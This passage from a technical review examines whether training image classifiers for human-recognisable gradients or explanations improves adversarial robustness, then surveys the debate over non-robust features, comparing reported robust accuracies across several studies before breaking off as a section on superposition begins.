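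These controls make it unlikely that size explains everything, but they do not show whether the successful targets worked because they were recognisable or because they carried information from a robust network, since they did both. Noack and colleagues found that SmoothGrad targets mostly worked better than raw gradients from the same robust network (14.25 against 8.2 per cent on CIFAR-10), and they credit the cleaner, more human-like pictures. However, SmoothGrad pictures are the gradients of a randomly smoothed network, so the comparison changed the source's robustness as well as how its gradients looked. The researchers also tuned the λs for raw gradients from the robust network and reused them for the other targets, which may have disadvantaged the scrambled and ordinary targets.

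### Keeping explanations stable under attack

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, used a different kind of explanation, the class activation map. This is a coarse grid laid over the picture, in which each cell holds that region's contribution to a class's score. The cells add up to the score. Their training penalises any change in these maps when someone attacks the picture:

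average over (x, y) of [ L(x, y) + γ D(x, x′) ]

D(x, x′) = ½ ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ½ Σ p(i | x′) ‖I(x, i) − I(x′, i)‖₁

Here x′ is the attacked picture, I(x, i) is the map for class i, and the sum runs over the incorrect classes, each weighted by the probability the network gives it. The network's map for the clean picture serves as the standard, so there is no outside target. One version of the method picks the x′ that changes the maps most, and the other picks the x′ that raises the ordinary loss most.

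This should work because an attack can't change the label without changing the maps. Suppose a picture scores 5 for "monkey" and 1 for "fish". To change the label to "fish", an attack has to close the gap of 4 by lowering the monkey score, raising the fish score, or both. Each map's cells add up to its score, so the two maps together must change by at least 4. If training keeps the total change below 4 for every permitted perturbation, no permitted attack can change the label to "fish".

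The argument doesn't depend on anyone understanding the maps. If the researchers rearranged the cells of every map in the same arbitrary order, the sums, the distances and the trained network would all stay the same. The method trains for stable explanations, which need not be recognisable. It also attacks pictures during training and penalises changes closely tied to the class scores, so it is closely related to adversarial training rather than an alternative to it.

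The robustness results are mixed too. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Boopathy and colleagues report 29 per cent robust accuracy on a residual network for the better version of their method, against 17 per cent for adversarial training. On a smaller network, adversarial training did better, with 28.5 per cent against 26 per cent. Penalising only the correct class's map gave 6.5 per cent on the residual network, about the same as ordinary training.

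Each figure comes from 200 test images, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points. The researchers checked for gradient masking by confirming that accuracy fell with more attack steps and with larger budgets. But their 200-step attack never brought the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy below 6 per cent, and on the reduced ImageNet the ordinary network's accuracy rose from 3 to 4 per cent when the budget grew from 6/255 to 8/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack could not do worse with it. The attack therefore missed some adversarial examples even on undefended networks.

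### Targets that do not come from a robust classifier

Ganz and colleagues set out to avoid both adversarial examples and robust teachers. Their loss adds a term for every class t:

L(x, y) + λ Σₜ [ 1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), g(x, t)) ]

Here ∇fₜ(x) is the gradient of the network's score for class t, and g(x, t) is the target. The simplest targets point from the training picture x towards a picture r that represents the class, so g = r − x. For r, the researchers tried one arbitrary training picture per class, the average of all the class's pictures, and the picture in the class nearest to x.

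The researchers used a diffusion model to produce a more elaborate target. They added a moderate amount of noise to x and used the model to estimate the gradient of Srinivas and colleagues' ideal classifier for the noisy picture.

This rise in robustness is the most credible of the three because it was measured with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small residual network, ordinary training gave zero robust accuracy at 8/255. Using a single arbitrary picture per class as the target raised it to 13.5 per cent, and the diffusion targets raised it to 24 per cent. Adversarial training gave 37.6 per cent. On STL, which has larger pictures and only 5,000 training examples, the diffusion targets did better than adversarial training, with 43.5 per cent against 28.3 per cent at 4/255.

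A toy experiment suggests how the method works. Ganz and colleagues placed two classes of points along a line in a plane. An ordinary network separated them perfectly, but its decision boundary ran close to the line, and an attack that moved points off it reduced accuracy to zero. The nearest-neighbour targets all pointed along the line. Training on them moved the boundary away from the points, and accuracy under attack rose to 75.5 per cent. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' account, in which robustness comes from removing sensitivity to changes off the data manifold.

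Even these targets are more than recognisable, because they are also the gradients of smooth classifiers. The direction r − x is exactly the gradient of a classifier that scores each class by minus half the squared distance from x to r. When r is fixed for each class, the difference between two such scores is a linear function of the picture, so this classifier is very smooth. The ideal classifier behind the diffusion target must classify noisy pictures, so it must also tolerate small changes. Neither classifier was trained adversarially, but a network trained to match their gradients may become smooth too.

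Ganz and colleagues also found that a larger λ produced both more recognisable gradients, judged by eye, and higher robust accuracy. This is weaker support than it seems, because raising λ strengthens all of the term's effects, not only its effect on recognisability. They did not measure the size or smoothness of the gradients after training, or compare their method with a penalty on gradient size.

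One result from Ganz and colleagues counts against a simple version of claim (b). In a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, the simple targets produced gradients that they judged to be better aligned than an ordinary network's. Robust accuracy was still at most 0.21 per cent under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, though it was about 14 to 15 per cent under ℓ2 attacks.

### Separating size, direction and smoothness

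Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, ran the comparison that the earlier work lacked. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern vision network, on ImageNet with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient:

λ₁ L(x, y) + λ₂ (ε/σ) ‖∇L(x, y)‖₁

The constant σ adjusts for the scaling of pixel values. The training used no target pictures and no attacked images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the network was 51.6 per cent accurate, compared with 56.1 per cent for a network trained adversarially and zero for one trained ordinarily.

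The penalised network's gradients also became recognisable. In the ordinary network, the gradient's magnitude tended to be lower where the picture had strong edges, with a correlation of −0.45. In both the penalised and the adversarially trained network, the correlation was +0.56. Penalising only the gradient's size therefore produced most of the robustness and a similar change in appearance, as one would expect if the appearance were largely a by-product.

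Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, which allows a rough comparison with the other methods. All figures are robust accuracies at 8/255.

| Method | Ordinary training | With the added term | Adversarial training | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noack and colleagues, best setting | 0.01% | 18.8% | 38.4% | 40-step projected gradient descent |
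| Boopathy and colleagues, residual network | 6% | 29% | 17% | 200-step projected gradient descent |
| Ganz and colleagues, diffusion targets | 0% | 24.0% | 37.6% | AutoAttack |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, gradient size only | 0% | 39.6% | 42.1% | AutoAttack |

The last two rows use the same attack and similar networks, and the networks with the added term have almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, about 78 per cent. The training schedules differ, so the gap of nearly 16 points does not come from a controlled comparison. Still, recognisable targets improved robustness much less than a penalty that does not depend on what gradients look like.

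Smaller gradients may be a rival explanation for the robustness, but they may also be how alignment produces it. Suppose the target lies along the manifold in the earlier example, where the gradient has a component of 1 along the manifold and 3 off it. If the network needs the on-manifold component to tell the classes apart, it can improve the alignment only by reducing the off-manifold one. Cutting the off-manifold component from 3 to 1/3 shortens the whole gradient by two-thirds, from about 3.2 to 1.05. In that case the alignment did cause the robustness, but any other method that removed the useless component would have caused it too, whether or not people recognised what was left.

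In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained class gradients to point in the same direction as a map of the picture's edges, computed with simple filters, without penalising the gradients' size. Robust accuracy on ImageNet reached 35 per cent, which they regard as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. This is the closest anyone has come to replicating Ganz and colleagues' result on a large dataset. The original method reached only 5.5 per cent under ℓ∞ attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

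But an edge map is the same whichever class the gradient belongs to. A network can't learn from it which features distinguish a dog from a cat, so the gain can't come from the target supplying that knowledge. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also don't report the size or smoothness of this network's gradients, although they do for the others.

A variant of the training matched the gradient's absolute values, instead of the gradient itself, to the edges of the picture. The resulting maps looked like those edges, but the network was not robust. The signs of the gradient flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the absolute values hid this. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of +1 and −1. Brightening both by 0.03 has no net effect on the score, but brightening the first and darkening the second by the same amount raises it by 0.06. A saliency map that discards the signs would look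 the same if both gradients were +1. This is the clearest case of training that made a common form of explanation more recognisable but left the network vulnerable.

Smoothness matters because the gradient at the clean picture predicts an attack's effect only if the gradient stays roughly constant within the attack's budget. One measure of smoothness is the cosine between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a noisy copy. Some researchers call a training method based on this measure GradAlign, and *SORA* (2026) also uses the name, but the method is unrelated to whether people recognise the gradient. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' tests, the size penalty and adversarial training produced gradients of similar size at clean pictures. When the researchers moved the pictures in the direction of an attack, the size-penalised network's gradients grew faster than the adversarially trained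 network's, which is consistent with its lower robust accuracy.

The activation function, the non-linear step within each layer, also had a large effect. The common ReLU function has a sharp corner at zero, so a ReLU network's gradient can change abruptly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the size penalty and got 6.8 per cent robust accuracy on ImageNet with ReLU, but 30 per cent with GELU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave about 32 per cent with either. This may explain why earlier size penalties looked weak. It also casts some doubt on Noack and colleagues' control, because they used ReLU networks and a penalty on size alone might have done better with a smooth activation.

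### Gradients that only defeat the attack

In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019), Chan, Tay and colleagues used a second network, as in generative adversarial networks, to train a classifier's gradients to contain the information needed to reconstruct a natural image. They reported 15.5 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein retrained the network and measured 0.26 per cent with AutoAttack, according to their code repository *AutoAttack* (2020). They did not test the original weights, so retraining might account for part of the difference, but their result is close to that of a network with no defence.

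This was an extreme case of a common problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Noack et al. and Boopathy et al. relied mainly on projected gradient descent, so the robust accuracies they reported could be too high by a similar amount.

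Masking is a much less likely explanation for the later results. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran further checks for the size penalty. Doubling the number of steps for most of the attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Adversarial examples made on a different network worked less well than those made on the network itself, whereas masking often produces the reverse. As the budget grew, accuracy fell smoothly towards zero.

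### Comparison with the best robust models

None of the three interpretability methods appears on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10. In April 2026 the top model there was still an adversarially trained one from 2024, which keeps 73.7 per cent accuracy at 8/255, about three times what Ganz and colleagues achieved with diffusion targets. Much of the gap comes from the model's size and its 300 million synthetic training images. But even an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with no extra data reaches 52.5 per cent on the same leaderboard, more than double the 24 per cent that Ganz and colleagues obtained with that architecture.

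Ganz and colleagues' alignment term did better when added to adversarial training. Adding it to TRADES, a widely used variant, raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.5 to 45.8 per cent. Robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, which this training had not used, rose from 57.4 to 62.7 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary images rose by 1.6 points.

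## Non-robust features and what they imply for explanations

An ordinary network's noisy gradients may accurately show what the network uses, although attempts to train for recognisable gradients treat the noise as a fault to correct. If the network classifies photographs partly by patterns that people can't see, its gradients should look strange to people, and a tidier explanation would leave out some of what it uses. This idea grew out of work on why adversarial examples exist, beginning with a toy problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

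### One strong feature and many weak ones

The problem comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, an early version of their paper on the gradients of robust networks. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability 0.7, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1

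Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 2/√d, or 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its sign matches the class only 50.8 per cent of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average is centred on 0.02y with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when noise shifts it more than two standard deviations away from the correct sign. A classifier that uses the average is therefore right 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the strong feature alone.

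An attacker now moves every weak feature by 0.04 towards the wrong class. Each move is only a twenty-fifth of that feature's noise, but together they shift the centre of the average from 0.02y to −0.02y, and accuracy falls to 2.3 per cent. The same move takes a strong feature of 1 to 0.96, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 70 per cent accuracy against any attack that moves features by less than 1.

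Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape the conflict, however much data it is trained on. If the attack's budget is at least 2η, a classifier that errs on a fraction δ of ordinary inputs is right on at most (7/3)δ of attacked ones. At 97.7 per cent ordinary accuracy, that limit is about 5.4 per cent. The attack gives the weak features of a +1 input exactly the distribution they have in an ordinary −1 input. Only the strong feature still differs, being +1 in 70 per cent of attacked +1 inputs and 30 per cent of ordinary −1 inputs. A classifier that correctly answers "+1" on the attacked inputs will therefore wrongly answer "+1" on ordinary −1 inputs at least 3/7 as often.

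In this problem, the vulnerable classifier has not made a mistake, because it uses real information that any classifier would need to get above 70 per cent. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels barely correlated with the label, even some in the background, while adversarial training used only pixels above a certain correlation. When the researchers removed the weakly correlated pixels and trained a classifier in the ordinary way, it performed about as well as the adversarially trained one.

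### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended this picture to real datasets. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of +1 and −1:

f is ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, where ρ > 0

f is γ-robustly useful if the average of [ min over δ within the budget of y · f(x + δ) ] is at least γ, where γ > 0

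A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero, but an attacker can push that usefulness below zero. In the toy problem, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which falls to 0.36 under attack. The average of the weak features, scaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 0.89, which falls to −0.89. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it favours the average of the weak features over the strong feature.

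These definitions do not mention people. A non-robust feature could in principle be one that people recognise, so its invisibility needs separate evidence.

The definitions are also very permissive. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls them vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features by this standard. For example, one could change a robust feature's value only at inputs that never occur naturally but lie very close to inputs that do. The altered feature is just as useful on real data, but a tiny perturbation reverses it. So the claim that photographs contain fragile but informative patterns depends on the experiments, since the definitions alone can't establish it.

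### Training on one kind of feature

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust features. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network as the training picture did. They gave the result the training picture's label. The features that the robust network used should then match the label, while all other features came from the unrelated picture and should not help a new network predict the label.

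As a control, they built a "non-robust" set in the same way with an ordinary network. These pictures still looked mostly like the unrelated starting pictures, so a person would think the labels were wrong. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on normal test pictures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
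| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, "robust" set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, "non-robust" set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The network trained on the "robust" set resisted some attacks, even though its training included none. Training on the "non-robust" set, whose pictures looked mislabelled, still produced a network with 87.7 per cent accuracy on normal pictures.

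Their other experiment used adversarial examples as training data. They chose a wrong target class for each picture, attacked the picture until an ordinary network gave it that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures looked normal but had the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on clean pictures with correct labels.

When they picked the targets at random, the new network scored 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 87.9 per cent on the reduced ImageNet. In a harder version, each class always had the same target, so every bird had the label "cat" and every cat "deer". The new network still gave 43.7 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures their correct labels, and only 16.2 per cent the shifted ones. If it had learned from the visible animals, it would have called a clean bird a cat. On the reduced ImageNet, 64.4 per cent got their correct labels.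 The small perturbations must therefore have contained information about what the target class looks like in clean pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this by running the fixed-target attacks against an adversarially trained network, which small perturbations rarely fool. Networks trained on the resulting pictures learned from the visible animals, and gave the shifted label to 65.5 per cent of clean pictures and the correct label to 5.8 per cent.

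The theory also suggests why an attack made on one network often fools another. If both networks have learned the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data, reversing those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by attacks made on the ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, but the theory predicted this correlation.

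### The dilemma for explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from these results that a faithful explanation of an ordinary network would be partly meaningless to people, because the network relies on features they can't recognise. An explanation of "dog" that shows only ears and a muzzle is therefore incomplete. On this view, better explanation tools can't solve the problem while the network stays the same. Making the network both robust and interpretable requires training it with human priors, meaning assumptions about which features people would accept as reasons.

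"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" criticises methods that make explanations look more natural, such as SmoothGrad, for hiding features the network uses. The criticism of SmoothGrad is fair, because a SmoothGrad saliency map describes the randomly smoothed version of a network, which is a different and more robust classifier.

The argument assumes that networks use these features, that people cannot recognise them, and that a faithful explanation must include them. Each assumption is open to challenge.

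### Do networks use fragile features?

Many of the early objections appeared in August 2019 in the online journal *Distill*, which published comments on the paper together with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) questioned the experiment with random targets. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label. But attacks towards "cat" raise it slightly and attacks towards "dog" lower it, which creates a weak correlation with the new label. A network can learn this correlation, so it may be learning from a visible feature after all.

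To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the random-target pictures. It labelled 23.5 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A deep network might score higher using the same leakage. With fixed targets, the classifier scored 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, because the visible features now consistently indicated the wrong class. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-target experiment. The 43.7 per cent accuracy from that experiment is therefore much better evidence that non-robust features are predictive than the 63.3 per cent from the random-target experiment.

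Later repetitions with fixed targets gave lower figures. Nakkiran got 23.7 per cent with ℓ∞ attacks and 33.2 per cent with ℓ2 attacks, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 21.9 per cent. All are well above chance, so the effect appears to be real, but its size depends heavily on the set-up. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, the network gave the shifted label 40.4 per cent of the time, more often than the correct one, so networks don't always prefer fragile features when these conflict with robust ones.

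Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without any attack. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled, with the wrong labels and unaltered pixels. A new network trained on these scored 49.7 per cent on the test set. Wallace argues that the wrong labels carried information about what the first network had learned. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation, and Wallace regards the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of it.

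Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that Wallace's result is distillation of features, which is what they had proposed. If the first network connects green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the new network will learn that connection. Their example also exposes a weakness, since people can see a green background. Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from wrong labels using only features people can see. It does not explain the fixed-target experiment as easily. In that experiment, every cat is labeled "deer" whether or not it resembles one, so the choice of label gives no information about the individual picture, and the information about deer must come from the perturbation.

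Nakkiran showed that a perturbation need not contain such information. He trained ten further networks on the same task and searched for changes that made the target network give the wrong class while the other ten still gave the right one:

minimise L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the wrong class, y is the right one, and the fᵢ are the other networks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled f on 98.6 per cent of pictures but fooled a newly trained network on only 0.8 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary projected gradient descent. When Nakkiran used these examples as fixed-target training data, the new network learned only from the visible objects, giving the correct label to 2.5 per cent of clean pictures and the shifted label to 75.9 per cent.

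So at least some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one trained network and carry no useful feature that another network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and say they never claimed that every adversarial example works through useful features. They argue that fixing a network's quirks would not be enough, because an attacker could still reverse the useful but fragile features. They also point out that, as their theory would predict, Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn useful features.

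This leaves open how common each kind is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attack one network, then show the original and attacked pictures to four others with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. If the average output of the four hardly changes, the attack probably exploited a quirk of the first network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug. If it changes as much as it would between clean pictures of the two classes, the attack probably altered features that all the networks use.

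On CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs when the budget was very small, while most used shared features at larger budgets. Adversarial training protected against both kinds, and attackers then needed a budget of about 32/255 before they mainly altered shared features. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Their test also assumes that whatever the five networks share comes from the data, although networks with the same architecture and training could share a quirk. Such a quirk is less likely to be the full explanation because Ilyas and colleagues observed transfer between architectures.

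### Useful only for classification?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help classifiers but doubt that they contain much real information about the pictures. They built "robust" and "non-robust" datasets by Ilyas and colleagues' method and used them to train networks, without labels, to recognise altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained on the original pictures.

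Across all the kinds of training Li and colleagues tried, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the "robust" CIFAR-10 set and 0.307 for the "non-robust" set. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 0.672 and 0.134, although ordinary classification training on the "non-robust" set still gave 0.645. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained to classify, but poorly between networks trained for different tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a kind of training.

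The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Each "non-robust" picture consists mainly of an unrelated visible object, with a faint pattern that matches the label, whereas in the "robust" pictures the visible object itself matches the label. Without labels, nothing in training pushes a network towards the faint pattern. Li and colleagues' result does make it harder to argue that non-robust features are as real as ears and tails and that people merely fail to see them. But a faithful explanation of a classifier has to describe what that classifier uses, including shortcuts that another kind of network would ignore, so the finding does little to weaken the dilemma for explanations.

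Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer another rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They propose that superposition, a way networks store features, is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, and perhaps the primary one.

### Could people recognise the fragile features?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but brittleness doesn't by itself make a feature incomprehensible. If a change too faint to see reverses a feature, people can't be detecting it the way the network does, but they may still be able to recognise what it normally responds to.

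Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, explored this question with linear features that separate trucks from frogs. For such a feature, robust usefulness is ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows in proportion to the budget:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × (the most the feature can change per unit of budget)

Goh started with a standard set of patterns computed from the pictures. The finely detailed ones were less useful and less robust, and no pattern in the set was clearly both useful and non-robust. He could make useful, non-robust features either by combining many weak patterns, as in the toy problem, or by mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. In that mixture, all the useful information comes from the robust pattern, which a person might well recognise, and the fragile pattern adds only sensitivity.

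If all non-robust features were mixtures of this kind, the dilemma would largely disappear, because a faithful explanation could show the recognisable pattern and add a warning about the sensitivity. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the fixed-target experiment rules this out. With such mixtures, an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the useful part would still match the original object. A network trained on the attacked pictures would then associate the useful part with the wrong label and do badly on clean pictures.

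Springer and colleagues propose that non-robust features are connected to what people recognise in an image, which they call entanglement. For example, a network might detect a dog by the fine texture of its nose or the edges of its whiskers. These patterns are small enough for an attack to erase or imitate, and would look like noise if seen alone as a perturbation, but they belong to recognisable parts of the dog. Alternatively, non-robust features might respond to accidents of the dataset unrelated to the visible animal.

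To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, Springer and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images with wrong labels, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on images altered to match a robust network's activations, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks could do no better than chance.

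With random targets, the CIFAR-10 networks scored 21 to 23 per cent on pictures made with robust networks. With fixed targets, which control for leakage, they scored 11 to 14 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Springer and colleagues argue that the fixed-target scores are a lower bound, because any robust features the network learned would push it towards wrong answers. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the fixed-target network scored 22 to 24 per cent, compared with their estimate of about 11 per cent for chance.

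The test also works only if the altered pictures contain no unrelated fragile patterns. Crawford and colleagues later applied their measure to "robust" training sets made by a similar method and found non-robust features still in them. Entanglement could explain this, since giving a picture a dog's nose would also give it the nose's texture. But the method could equally let in fragile patterns unrelated to the nose. The results support some entanglement, but they don't establish that most fragile features are pieces of recognisable ones.

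There is also evidence that networks can learn from material people find meaningless, even when no adversarial attack is involved. In another *Distill* comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify pictures using only their high-frequency part, the finest detail. Ilyas and colleagues welcomed this as a further example of useful features that people can't interpret.

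Even if entanglement is common, familiar explanations can be unreliable, because they can describe what usually accompanies a unit's response without identifying what would change it. Suppose a unit responds to the texture of dogs' noses, and a researcher labels it "dog's nose" after looking at photographs that activate it. The label correctly predicts the unit's response to most natural photographs. Under attack, however, the unit can stop responding while the nose remains in plain view, or respond strongly to a picture of a lorry.

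### What a faithful explanation can leave out

Every explanation leaves something out, so the dilemma is serious only if the missing features matter to the label. One rough estimate of how much they matter comes from CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 4.4 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary one. If the difference comes from giving up fragile features, a network can do nearly as well without them. The ordinary network may still rely on them heavily, even if it could have reached most of its accuracy using visible features.

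In a more direct test by Springer and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 94.1 per cent on normal test pictures and 69.2 per cent on pictures made with a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The score may have fallen partly because the altered pictures look artificial. Features that survive this processing still seem to be enough for most of the network's correct answers, though far from all of them.

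An explanation limited to recognisable features could therefore be a fair guide to an ordinary network's labels on everyday pictures but a poor guide to its behaviour under attack, where the missing features decide the label. Whether the explanation counts as faithful depends on its use. The omission may be tolerable to someone checking whether a classifier uses the animal or the background, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether an attacker can change the label.

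The dilemma also assumes that people can understand only what they can see. Botanists can't see the ultraviolet markings on petals, but they can measure and name them, and could understand a classifier that used them. If researchers found a good description of a fragile pattern, an explanation could include it and still be meaningful. The experiments with mislabelled pictures don't rule this out. They show that fragile patterns carry information, but they don't name the patterns.

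### Putting human priors into training

Adversarial training already builds in one crude human prior, that changes within the perturbation budget should not affect the label. Ilyas and colleagues interpret it this way, as a preference about which features to learn.

Their "robust" training set tests more directly how much recognisable features can improve robustness, because it changes the data but not the training method. The results are modest. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network trained on this set kept 21.9 per cent accuracy, less than a third of what adversarial training achieved. Li and colleagues measured 18.9 per cent on their own version with AutoAttack, so a weak attack probably does not explain the gain. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, however, accuracy was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. That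 budget is much larger, since it allows ℓ2 changes of up to about 1.74 in an image with 3,072 values.

Crawford and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the non-robust features that remain in the "robust" set. Li and colleagues think the data is only part of the problem and the training method also has to change. A toy example by Nakkiran supports the second explanation. Each image is entirely black or white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent are mislabelled. The only useful feature is overall brightness, which is visible to people. With pixel values centred on −1 and +1, a simple linear classifier is robust to any change of up to 0.9 per pixel.

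Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but training continued until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to give different answers to nearly identical pictures, which left its decision boundary close to almost every picture. Ilyas and colleagues note that the vulnerability disappears without label noise or overfitting. So a network can be vulnerable even when the only feature in the data is a recognisable one, and limiting a network to such features would not by itself make it robust.

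Giving up fragile features also lowers accuracy, which matters most where people want both accurate answers and reasons for them. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on attacked pictures scored 59 per cent on tissue slides, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, and 82 per cent on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers chose the targets at random, so leaked robust features could account for part of this accuracy.

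Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five sets. On the tissue slides, it fell from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent. But when Mouton and colleagues blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one on every set except pneumonia. On corrupted retinal scans, it scored 60.9 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the ordinary network.

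Non-robust features may sometimes mislead a network even on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of normal test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. Such a set is weak evidence by itself, because any two models that make different mistakes will each do better on some images. Mouton and colleagues suggest studying whether clinicians would prefer the more accurate network or the one that is easier to interpret and copes better with changed images. They expect the right choice to depend on where a hospital will use the model.

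## Superposition as a shared cause of opacity and vulnerability

The non-robust-features account attributes adversarial vulnerability to fragile patterns in the data that predict the label. Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. An attacker can then disturb one feature by changing others. Superposition also makes single units hard to interpret, because each unit takes part in several features. If superposition causes both problems, reducing it should make a network easier to understand and harder to attack.

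### Overlapping features

Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the space of its activations. A feature that is active with strength aᵢ adds aᵢvᵢ to the activations h. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto that feature's direction:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, the unwanted change in a feature's reading when other features that overlap with it are active. Directions at right angles have an overlap vⱼ · vᵢ of zero and do not interfere. But a layer with 20 dimensions can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores 100 features, some of them must overlap.

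Overlap between features causes little error on ordinary data, provided that most features are inactive on any one input. If 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, a photograph that fully activates only one of them adds 0.1 to the target's reading. The network can remove this error by subtracting a small constant and setting negative results to zero.

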